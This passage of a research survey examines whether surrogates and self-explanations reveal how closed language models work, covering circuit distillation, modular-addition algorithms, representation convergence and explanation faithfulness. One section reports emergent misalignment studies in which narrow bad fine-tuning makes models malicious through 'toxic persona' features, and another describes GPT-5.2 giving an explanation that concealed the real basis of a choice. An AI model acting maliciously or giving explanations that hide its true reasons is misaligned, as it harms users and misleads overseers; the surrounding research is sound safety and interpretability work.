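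The student kept much of the teacher's circuit. Both models had an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) for detecting the numbers, one for carrying them to the end of the text and one for finding the successor. But the student had lost a head that responds to repeated items, and one block of its network performed the functions of two in the teacher. The student also depended far more on each remaining part. Disabling the number-detecting head reduced the preference for the correct answer by 33% in the teacher and 88% in the student. Disabling the successor head reduced it by 35% and 78%.

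Haskins and Adams also devised a score for how closely two models' components match in activity and importance. It was .95 for GPT-2 and its student, and .98 for Llama 3.1-8B and a student half its size. But GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored .77 even though they differ in design and neither was trained to imitate the other, so .95 is less impressive than it seems.

They argue that similar performance doesn't show similar internals, because BERT and its student had a smaller performance gap than the GPT-2 pair but a lower matching score. This comparison is weak evidence, since BERT's student could not do the task and on average scored the wrong number slightly higher than the right one. The changes inside DistilGPT2 are better evidence for the same conclusion. The conditions were also more favourable than an outsider would have with a closed model, because all three students were trained on their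 teachers' probabilities and the Llama student started as a copy of its teacher with some layers removed.

Training can target the student's internals directly. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds an objective that aligns chosen components of the student with the teacher's circuit for a task. This requires access to the teacher's internal vectors, so it can't be used on a closed model.

### A student that people can read

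If a student won't reproduce the teacher's internals, one can still choose a student whose workings are easy to follow. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) does this with ProtoSurE, a classifier that learns from a language model's labels. ProtoSurE is closer to a fitted approximation than to a surrogate language model, although it covers a whole task and not just one input.

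ProtoSurE works as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences and turn each one into a vector.
2. Compare each vector with a set of learned prototypes, each of which is represented by a typical sentence from the training data, such as praise for a clean room.
3. Multiply each similarity by the prototype's weight for a class, such as "positive", and add up the results.

In Wei and colleagues' example, "The staff were incredibly helpful" has a similarity of 0.88 to a service prototype with a weight of 0.80, so it adds 0.70 to the score for "positive". The explanation is exact for ProtoSurE, but not necessarily for the language model.

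Wei and colleagues report that ProtoSurE gives the same label as the language model on 89.6% of texts, averaged over four open models and four datasets. They call this overall fidelity, but it doesn't measure whether the explanations are right. On hotel reviews, agreement with Llama 3.1-8B reaches 96.5% after only 128 training examples. Most hotel reviews are clearly positive or negative, so any decent classifier would probably agree with Llama on nearly all of them. Comparison with an independently trained student, like the one in Stanton and colleagues' control, would show how much of the agreement comes from imitation.

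Another test of the explanations deletes the sentences that ProtoSurE ranks as important and runs the target model again. This is better evidence because it measures the target's response. On the four open models, ProtoSurE did better on average than SHAP and three other attribution methods.

ProtoSurE was tested on only one closed model, GPT-4o mini, using hotel reviews, and its margins over other methods were tiny. Deleting the sentence it ranked highest changed the model's decision in 19.7% of cases, compared with 18.8% for SHAP. On a measure of how much the model's confidence falls when the important sentences are removed, ProtoSurE scored .005, and explanations written by GPT-4o mini itself scored .004. The corresponding figure for Llama 3.1-8B on the same dataset was .141. GPT-4o mini's answers may not depend much on any one sentence of a hotel review, in which case no method could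 find an important one.

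## Do findings about an open model's internals hold for a closed model?

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for explanations that deleting sentences can't provide. Some researchers study attention. Each attention head gives every earlier token an attention weight and copies information from those tokens in proportion to these weights. Others look for circuits, like the one that Haskins and Adams traced in GPT-2. Others look for directions in a model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, that might correspond to a concept such as sarcasm. They can test a sarcasm direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and checking whether the output becomes more sarcastic.

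A finding about a model's internals applies to one set of weights. Outsiders can't check it on a closed model, so they have to compare open models with each other or, in a few cases, compare an open model with what a developer has published about its own closed model.

### Two ways to add numbers on a clock

Networks that give the same answers can arrive at them by different methods. A well-studied example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59 instead of 12, and found that the networks used two main methods.

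Both methods place the numbers evenly around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where the 1 is.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is near the centre of the circle, on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is much further out on the same line, and the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 is on that line too. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

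If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Both scores are highest when *c* is the correct sum, but the Pizza score has an extra factor that shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the inputs in 10 + 4 = 2 and 11 + 5 = 4 both have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza method can't distinguish the two sums. The networks compensate for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

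Which method a network learns depends on seemingly minor design choices. The Clock method has to multiply the inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, and found that the method learned switched abruptly between the two. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel or used more complicated methods. An explanation of one network could therefore easily be wrong about another, even if both learned the same task from the same data.

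In this case, seeing a network's output scores, not just its answers, gives an outsider a clue to which method it uses. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence from the outputs alone, on a scale where 0 means the distance completely determines the score. A typical Pizza network scored .17 and a typical Clock network .85. But they could design this test only because they had already looked inside the networks and knew which two formulas to compare. For a task like judging a legal argument, nobody has a list of candidate methods to test against GPT-4o's log-probabilities.

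McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The networks' version is less exact, because each group of neurons responds to all the numbers that are close to the correct answer on its own circle. Many numbers fit any one group, but only the correct answer fits all the groups well. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and others with up to four layers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that these networks all compute the same geometric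 map through different intermediate steps.

Both sides can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Clock and Pizza networks both narrow down the answer using several circles, but only Clock networks multiply their inputs in the attention layer. A general description is therefore more likely to hold for another model, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of switching off a particular component.

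### How similar are open models inside?

For language models, the most direct comparison comes from Chlenski and colleagues, who extended their fidelity scores to internal measurements. Their mechanistic fidelity is the squared correlation between the same internal measurement in two models, and they computed it for the ten pairs among the five open models they ran themselves. Cross-level fidelity is the squared correlation between an internal measurement in the surrogate and the target's attributions. It requires the surrogate's weights but not the target's, so it also works for closed targets that return log-probabilities.

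Apart from attention, their measurements come from splitting an attribution into factors. If deleting segment *i* changes the final vector by Δ*z*, then

$$a_i = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \; \lVert v \rVert \; \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

where *v* is the direction that separates the two answers. The length of *v* is fixed for a given model and task, so the attribution depends on the size of the change, ‖Δ*z*‖, and on its alignment with *v*. In the earlier toy model, the two changes had the same size, √5, but alignments of 1 and 0, which is why only the first affected the log-odds.

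These are the median results on BoolQ:

| Internal measurement | Agreement between open models: all segments | Agreement: passage sentences | Share of another model's attributions explained: all segments | Share explained: passage sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (average over heads and layers) | .904 | – | .002 | .029 |
| Size of the change | .843 | .599 | .108 (ignoring sign) | .425 (ignoring sign) |
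| Alignment with the answer direction | .201 | .137 | .257 | .183 |

For comparison, an open model's own attributions explain about .4 of another model's.

One model's attention explains almost nothing about another model's attributions, so similar attention patterns do not show that two models rely on the same parts of the text. Even Qwen 2.5-0.5B, which is useless as a surrogate on this task, distributes its attention much as the larger models do.

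Another reason for doubt is that a measurement can be very stable across models without capturing what other measurements capture, let alone what determines the answer. Chlenski and colleagues summarised attention in three ways, all of which agree well between models. One of them, rollout, follows attention through successive layers instead of averaging it. It agrees between models at .861, but within the same model it is almost uncorrelated with the other two.

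Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an "access–validity inversion". Reading attention weights requires full access to a model. The weights agree very well between models, but they barely predict which deletions will change the answer. Deleting sentences requires only log-probabilities and measures that effect directly. An auditor with an open surrogate should therefore delete sentences from the surrogate's input rather than read its attention weights.

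The inversion is less general than its name suggests. The comparison favours deletions because it uses one model's deletion effects to predict another's, but uses internal measurements to predict a different kind of quantity. Attention is at a particular disadvantage because its weights are never negative and so can't show whether a sentence counts for or against an answer. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions, attention explained .199 of the variance in their magnitude over all segments and .136 on passage sentences. Both figures are still modest, and part of the .199 arises because the question receives a lot of attention and deleting it has a large effect.

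The size of the change does better. On passage sentences, it explains .425 of the unsigned attributions, or .398 after correcting for sentence length. Over all segments, it explains only .108, because deleting a general instruction moves the final vector far without changing the answer much. An internal measurement in one model can therefore give a fair idea of how much each passage sentence matters to another model, but not of which answer the sentence supports.

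The instructions also inflate the agreement on size. Deleting an instruction changes every model's final vector a lot, whatever the passage contains. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the sizes among segments with the same role and position in the prompt, the agreement fell only from .843 to .681. For passage sentences, the same shuffle lowered it from .599 to .046. There is still agreement across models on how much a sentence changes their internal state, but .599 is a fairer measure of it than .843.

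### Does low alignment limit the attributions?

Chlenski and colleagues point out a problem with explaining low attribution fidelity by the models' disagreement about alignment. The explanation is plausible because the models agree on size, but on passage sentences the open models' attributions agree at .394, while their alignments agree at .137. Attribution agreement couldn't be so much higher if disagreement about alignment set a limit on attribution fidelity.

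For example, suppose both models respond to four deletions with changes of the same size, and *v* has length 1 in each.

| Deletion | Size (both models) | Surrogate: alignment | Target: alignment | Surrogate: attribution | Target: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

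The correlation between the alignments is exactly zero, while the squared correlation between the attributions is .96. The alignment score counts every deletion equally, including the three that hardly affect either model. The attributions depend mostly on the one deletion with a large effect, and the models agree on that one. Real deletions are less extreme, but most still have small effects, so the alignment score probably overstates how much the models differ for the purpose of explaining an answer.

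The similarity also depends on the layer. Chlenski and colleagues multiplied the vectors at every layer by *v*, as if that layer were the final one, and computed attributions from the results. Attribution fidelity stayed below about .08 for roughly the first half of the layers, rose steeply between 55% and 70% of the way through, and ended at about .40. A random direction in place of *v* gave .11, so part of this final agreement has nothing to do with the answer. The low scores in the early layers don't prove that the models differ there, because an early layer may store the relevant information in directions that *v* doesn't pick up. Still, agreement at the output doesn't guarantee agreement in the middle layers, where researchers often look for meaningful directions.

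### Are models converging on the same representations?

Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even if their designs and training data differ. The proposed reason is that all of the models approximate the statistical structure of the same world (*Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 2025). If the hypothesis is right, a finding about one capable model should apply to others.

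Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether models place the same inputs close together. For an input such as the Ansel Bridge passage, this means finding the few other texts whose vectors are nearest to it in each model and counting how many of these neighbours the two models share. More capable models share more neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming", although it notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

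The main dispute is now over which measure to use. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) compared the similarity scores with those that arise by chance. Researchers often compare many layers of two models and report the best match, so bigger models can score higher by chance because they have more layers to choose from. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), correcting for this largely removed the upward trend in measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), but the trend in shared neighbours remained. Models thus increasingly agree on which texts are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

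Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match over layers can remove a trend. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges is still an open question. As of late 2026, there is good evidence for shared neighbours, but the evidence for anything stronger is contested.

Even the strong version would not be enough to transfer a particular finding. If the same rotation were applied to every vector in a copy of a model, all neighbours and distances would stay the same, so the two models would have perfectly similar representations by any of these measures. But a direction that stands for deception in the original would generally stand for something else in the copy. Finding the matching direction requires knowing the rotation, which can't be worked out without vectors from both models, and a closed model returns none.

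Rotation can't explain the low agreement on alignment that Chlenski and colleagues found, because they computed each alignment within a single model, relative to that model's own answer direction. They call their results "ironic" given the Platonic hypothesis, because the models' outputs converge while their internal responses point in different directions relative to the answer. They concede that this doesn't rule out deeper similarity, and that the shared-neighbour test is less strict than theirs.

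They compared the two approaches by computing CKA for their ten pairs of open models. For intact prompts, pairs with more similar final vectors also had higher prediction fidelity. But pairs whose vectors changed in more similar ways after deletions tended to have lower attribution fidelity. Ten pairs from five models are too few to establish a general rule, but this result is a reason not to treat a high similarity score as a substitute for testing attributions.

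### Transferring a circuit from a small model to a large one

If two models don't share a coordinate system, one can try to learn a translation between them. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, did this for circuits. They used models from the same family, such as Llama 3 with one billion and three billion parameters. Their method works as follows:

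1. Give every attention head and every other processing block in the small model a score for its importance to a task. The one-billion-parameter Llama has 528 such components.
2. Multiply the scores by a table of weights, which turns them into predicted scores for the 700 components of the larger model.
3. Run the larger model on a normal input and on a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the task.
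4. Mix the two runs inside the larger model. Components with high predicted scores keep mostly their normal activations, and the others get mostly the corrupted ones.
5. Adjust the table until the mixed run gives nearly the same output as the normal run while keeping few components.

The evaluation of a predicted circuit keeps only the highest-ranked components, measures how much of the full model's performance remains, and repeats this for circuits of different sizes. The score is the area under the curve of performance against circuit size. It can exceed 1 because a circuit sometimes performs better than the whole model.

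One test used a table trained on other tasks to predict the circuit for a new one. Predicting from the one-billion-parameter Llama to the three-billion-parameter one, the table scored an average of .44 over six tasks. An untrained random table scored .25, and a direct analysis, in which the researchers scored the larger model's own components, reached .38.

On this target, a small model revealed more about the large model's circuit than direct analysis of the large model did. Shao and colleagues suggest that their scoring method works better on small models and so gives a cleaner signal. The result also reflects how badly the direct analysis did on this target. On other pairs, where the direct analysis worked well, the transferred circuits did much worse than the direct ones. The last column of this table, calculated from their averages, gives the transfer's gain over a random table as a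 share of the direct analysis's gain.

| Source → target | Random | Transferred to a new task | Direct analysis | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | .25 | .44 | .38 | 146% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | .25 | .46 | .73 | 44% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | .25 | .38 | .73 | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | .25 | .29 | .82 | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B → 3B | .25 | .29 | .87 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B → 3B | .26 | .31 | .87 | 8% |

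Almost nothing transferred for Qwen. Shao and colleagues report higher percentages because they divide the transferred score by the direct one without subtracting the random baseline. On multiple-choice questions, for example, they report about 28% recovery for the smallest Qwen pair, but a random table would get 23%.

In controls on the successful Llama pair, scrambling the small model's scores before translating them lowered the average result to about .30, so the transfer does use information from the small model. On easy science questions, however, scrambling lowered the result only from .47 to .40, so most of the success there came from the table. A table that matched components only by their depth in the model did no better than random.

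The method therefore supports a limited claim, that circuits of related models sometimes correspond in a way that carries over to tasks the table was not trained on. Outsiders can't use it on a closed model, because training the table required tens of thousands of examples and repeated interventions on the larger model's activations. Only a provider could do this for a closed model, and a provider can analyse the model directly. Shao and colleagues also did not test transfer between families, such as from Qwen to Llama, which is the situation most outsiders are in.

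### What developers found inside their own models

Developers occasionally publish studies of their closed models' internals, and these allow a direct check of whether open models work the same way.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, adds two-digit numbers. One pathway estimates the approximate size of the sum, another determines its last digit exactly, and the model combines the two. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three open models, including Llama 3.1-8B, and found numbers arranged along a helix. A number's position along the helix reflects its size, and its position around the helix repeats at regular intervals, including every ten. So the open models also represent size separately from the last digit.

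The two accounts differ on how the models then compute the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the open models rotate positions on the helix, much like the Clock method. The Anthropic researchers describe something closer to a memorised addition table, with features that respond, for example, when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The models may compute the sum differently, or the two teams' methods may have led them to describe similar computations differently. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza shows that it can be hard to tell which is true, even in tiny networks.

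Emergent misalignment provides a more thorough comparison. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, it can start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. These directions are known as features. The procedure had four steps:

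1. Record GPT-4o's activations on 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad examples.
2. Rank the 2.1 million features by how much more active they became.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, and keep the features that produce the most malicious answers without making the model incoherent.
4. Read the texts that activate these features most strongly, to find out what they represent.

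Ten features remained. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get the model to play one. Several others are active on sarcasm. Adding these features made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned versions less malicious. Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training data, and that the bad examples strengthened the imitation.

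Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied the same phenomenon in Qwen at about the same time. Wang and colleagues report that Soligo's team subtracted the average activations during good answers from those during malicious ones to get a single direction. Adding this direction made a well-behaved model malicious, and removing it improved many differently fine-tuned versions. The team also found separate directions for particular kinds of bad behaviour. These results match GPT-4o in the main respects, since it also has directions that control malicious behaviour in general and others that control specific forms of it. But the averaging method always produces one direction, so it can't show whether Qwen has a counterpart to each of GPT-4o's ten features.

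*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeats OpenAI's method more closely, using sparse autoencoders and the same 44 prompts on Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice, the four models gave malicious answers to test questions 17% to 35% of the time. In all four, the fine-tuning also strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features related to refusal and safety.

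The closest match to GPT-4o was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" version of itself. Steering with it produced malicious answers 62% of the time, more often than any of the fine-tuned models did. Vetter and colleagues consider it similar to OpenAI's toxic persona feature. In Gemma 2, steering with each of three features produced malicious answers more than 30% of the time. Each feature led to a different kind of malicious answer, as different features did in GPT-4o.

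Other results didn't match. Llama and Qwen had the fewest features that produced malicious behaviour. The features that best produced it weren't always good at suppressing it. Subtracting the strongest features of Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't consistently repair the fine-tuned models, whereas OpenAI's ten features could both produce and suppress the behaviour across several fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o.

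The models also look similar partly because of how Vetter and colleagues searched. Wang and colleagues selected features by their effects and then interpreted them, whereas Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidates per model largely by their descriptions, giving priority to themes that earlier studies had found, such as jailbreaks and sarcasm. This made them more likely to find the same kinds of feature again and to miss a cause that looked different. The descriptions are still informative. In Qwen, the chosen features produced malicious answers 3.3% of the time on average at their best setting, compared with 0.2% for random features, and Llama and Gemma 2 showed similar gaps.

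An outsider who had studied only Qwen could have correctly guessed that GPT-4o contains directions for malicious characters and that bad training examples strengthen them. They would have had little basis for predicting how strong those directions are or whether subtracting them would repair the model. Studying Gemma 3 27B would have given them a better estimate of the directions' strength, but nobody could have known that without looking inside GPT-4o.

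A safety researcher who finds a direction for deception in an open model can therefore reasonably suspect that a closed model has one too, at least if the trait is broad enough that many models could learn it from similar text. But the researcher still has no way to use the direction in the closed model. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while GPT-4o still passed their tests for malicious behaviour. OpenAI can watch for this warning sign because it can read GPT-4o's activations, but an outsider who finds a similar feature in Gemma can watch for it only there.

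## Why not query the closed model directly, or ask it to explain itself?

An auditor can find out which sentences a closed model's answer depends on by deleting sentences and asking again, without access to the model's internals. This is a serious objection to using a surrogate at all. To measure attribution fidelity between Qwen and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues had to delete each segment from GPT-4o's own prompts and record how its log-odds changed. Those changes are GPT-4o's attributions, so Qwen's attributions for the same prompts were at best a less accurate copy. An auditor has little reason to trust a surrogate without testing it, and after the test no longer needs it for the tested prompts.

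The usual reply is to test the surrogate on a sample of inputs and use it for the rest. Liu, Yu and colleagues test on at most 50 inputs per task. If the surrogate passes, each remaining input needs only one query to the closed model, to check that the two models' answers match, which cut their costs by about 90%.

A surrogate saves many queries to the closed model only if many inputs are left to explain after testing. A BoolQ prompt has 8.4 segments on average, so explaining one directly takes an average of 9.4 queries, or 94,000 for 10,000 prompts. Testing a surrogate on 500 of those prompts and checking its answers on the other 9,500 takes about 14,200 queries. With only 600 prompts, the direct method takes 5,640 queries and the surrogate takes 4,800, a saving that is hardly worth the loss of accuracy.

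The remaining inputs must also resemble the sample, and the provider must not have changed the model in the meantime. Even then, the sample indicates how often the surrogate is right, but not whether it is right in a particular case. If Qwen identifies GPT-4o's top sentence on 82% of high-support prompts, someone looking for common patterns in thousands of decisions may be able to accept errors on the other 18%. A loan applicant contesting one decision shouldn't have to accept that risk, since testing that decision directly takes only a handful of queries.

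### What direct explanation costs

The simplest direct method is leave-one-out, which the bridge example uses throughout. It takes one query for the intact prompt and one for each deleted segment. *ContextCite* can need fewer queries for long inputs. It deletes a random selection of sentences, about half of them on average, and records the log-odds of the original response. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a linear formula to the results, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, which is appropriate because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 99 queries.

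Random deletion also does better than leave-one-out when a passage states the decisive fact twice. Leave-one-out misses the fact because deleting one statement leaves the other in place. If each sentence has an even chance of being deleted, both statements are missing from about a quarter of the copies, so the formula can attribute some of the effect to each. On a short BoolQ prompt, though, random deletion uses 32 queries, compared with nine or ten for leave-one-out.

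MExGen, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for their text comparisons, adapts LIME and SHAP to generated text and can rank sentences as well as single words.

LIME is much more expensive. Liu, Yu and colleagues calculate that the 50,000 queries it needs to explain 50 inputs cost more than $100 on GPT-4o, or about a fifth of a cent per query. This assumes prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The cost is high mostly because LIME queries so many copies of each input. Leave-one-out can explain all 3,270 BoolQ prompts, 65 times as many inputs, with 30,786 queries. For short prompts and a target that returns log-probabilities, cost is rarely a good reason to prefer a surrogate, unless one wants attributions for single words. Leave-one-out then needs a query for each word, and BoolQ prompts have about 146 words each.

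### What it costs without log-probabilities

For a target such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, an outsider has to count repeated answers before and after each deletion. Suppose the model says "Yes" about half the time, and deleting a sentence changes this by five percentage points. With *n* replies before the deletion and *n* after it, the standard error of the measured change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

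Five points equal two standard errors when the standard error is 0.025, which requires *n* = 800 replies to each version of the prompt. The same 800 replies to the intact prompt can be compared with the replies for every deletion, so an average BoolQ prompt needs about 7,500 replies instead of 9.4 queries. At a fifth of a cent per reply, explaining 50 prompts would cost about $750 instead of $1. A model that reasons before it answers would cost more, because it has to generate its reasoning each time.

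Even with 800 replies on each side, random variation means that a true change of exactly five points would reach the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% requires about 1,600 replies on each side. Testing many sentences also produces false alarms. If none of eight sentences had any effect, at least one would still pass the threshold about 23% of the time.

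Large effects take far fewer replies to detect, because the number needed falls with the square of the change. A 20-point change needs only 50 replies on each side of the comparison, so a user can check whether one suspicious sentence decided the answer by querying the closed model directly. A surrogate is most attractive when the user wants a full set of graded attributions for thousands of prompts, which would take too many replies to get directly. But measuring the surrogate's attribution fidelity in this case also takes many replies, about 377,000 for a sample of just 50 prompts.

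### Do a model's explanations predict its answers?

Asking the model why it gave an answer takes one query and works with any API. The difficulty is finding out whether the explanation is true. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed a test called counterfactual simulatability, which asks whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to other questions. It works as follows:

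1. Record the model's answer to a question and its explanation.
2. Use language models to write related questions that the explanation should settle.
3. Show a reader the original question, answer and explanation, and have them infer the model's answer to each new question. They set aside any question that the explanation doesn't settle.
4. Ask the model the remaining questions. The explanation's precision is the share on which the reader was right.

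In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was sensible but led to a wrong prediction of GPT-4's next answer.

On yes/no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. Precision had almost no correlation (.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, although different raters' plausibility scores correlated at .388. Training a model to give explanations that people like is therefore unlikely to make the explanations more accurate.

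A precision of 81% has the same weakness as the neighbourhood accuracy of surrogates' explanations, because it doesn't show how well readers would have done without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this baseline. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes/no judgements about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar profile, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

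$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some useful information.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, which is close to what an auditor does with a surrogate. The model's own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The replacements kept 88% to 95% of the original gain.

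Mayne and colleagues emphasise the difference, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The similarity matters more for choosing between a surrogate and a self-explanation, because most of the useful information seems to concern how any capable model would weigh age or cholesterol, and another model can supply that. This is encouraging for surrogates on tasks like these, though the replacements came from the top models of each family, not from small open ones.

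An average gain can also hide bad failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Changing this one detail of the input showed that the principle can't have been the whole reason, which the explanation had not revealed.

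### Self-explanations against measured attributions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' self-explanations with direct attributions from MExGen that had been put into words, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence. They gave three open models a passage and a question, then had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

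| Explanation | Llama 3-8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence (MExGen) | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word (MExGen) | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming one sentence helped far more than the explanation a model wrote after answering, but naming one word didn't help, which is another reason to be careful with word-level explanations. The reasoning a model wrote before answering helped most, though much of that benefit carried over to predicting other models. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama, and an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models.

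Reasoning scores well on the test if it helps predict the next answer, whether or not it caused the first one. For instance, reasoning that points out that a passage never mentions a certain office helps predict that any careful model will decline to say when the office was founded. Hong and Roth therefore present their test as a measure of usefulness, which may differ from faithfulness.

These studies use short answers for the same reason that tests of attribution fidelity do. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that nobody can predict a whole summary from an explanation. At best, the explanation narrows the possibilities, for example to summaries that mention an opening ceremony.

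### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Asking a model about itself would have an advantage over using any surrogate if the model had access to facts about itself that no outsider could learn from its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have such access by fine-tuning them to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first and compared how well the two predicted the first model's responses to new kinds of prompts.

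Llama 3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training data didn't close the gap. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further fine-tuning, its predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%), although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

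The second model in this experiment resembles a distilled surrogate, so its poor results are a reason for caution about imitation. But Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would answer can run it. The models trained to predict themselves also failed on tasks involving longer responses, such as predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write.

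In another of their tests, which is closer to explanation, Llama and GPT-4o predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, which had studied Llama's behaviour, was correct 76.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Llama therefore had no advantage on the question most like an attribution.

Researchers disagree about what the main result means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another without introspection, because the two had different training data or learn differently. Testing each pair in both directions rules out the simplest version of this objection, that one model is just better at predicting, but each model may still predict responses like its own more easily.

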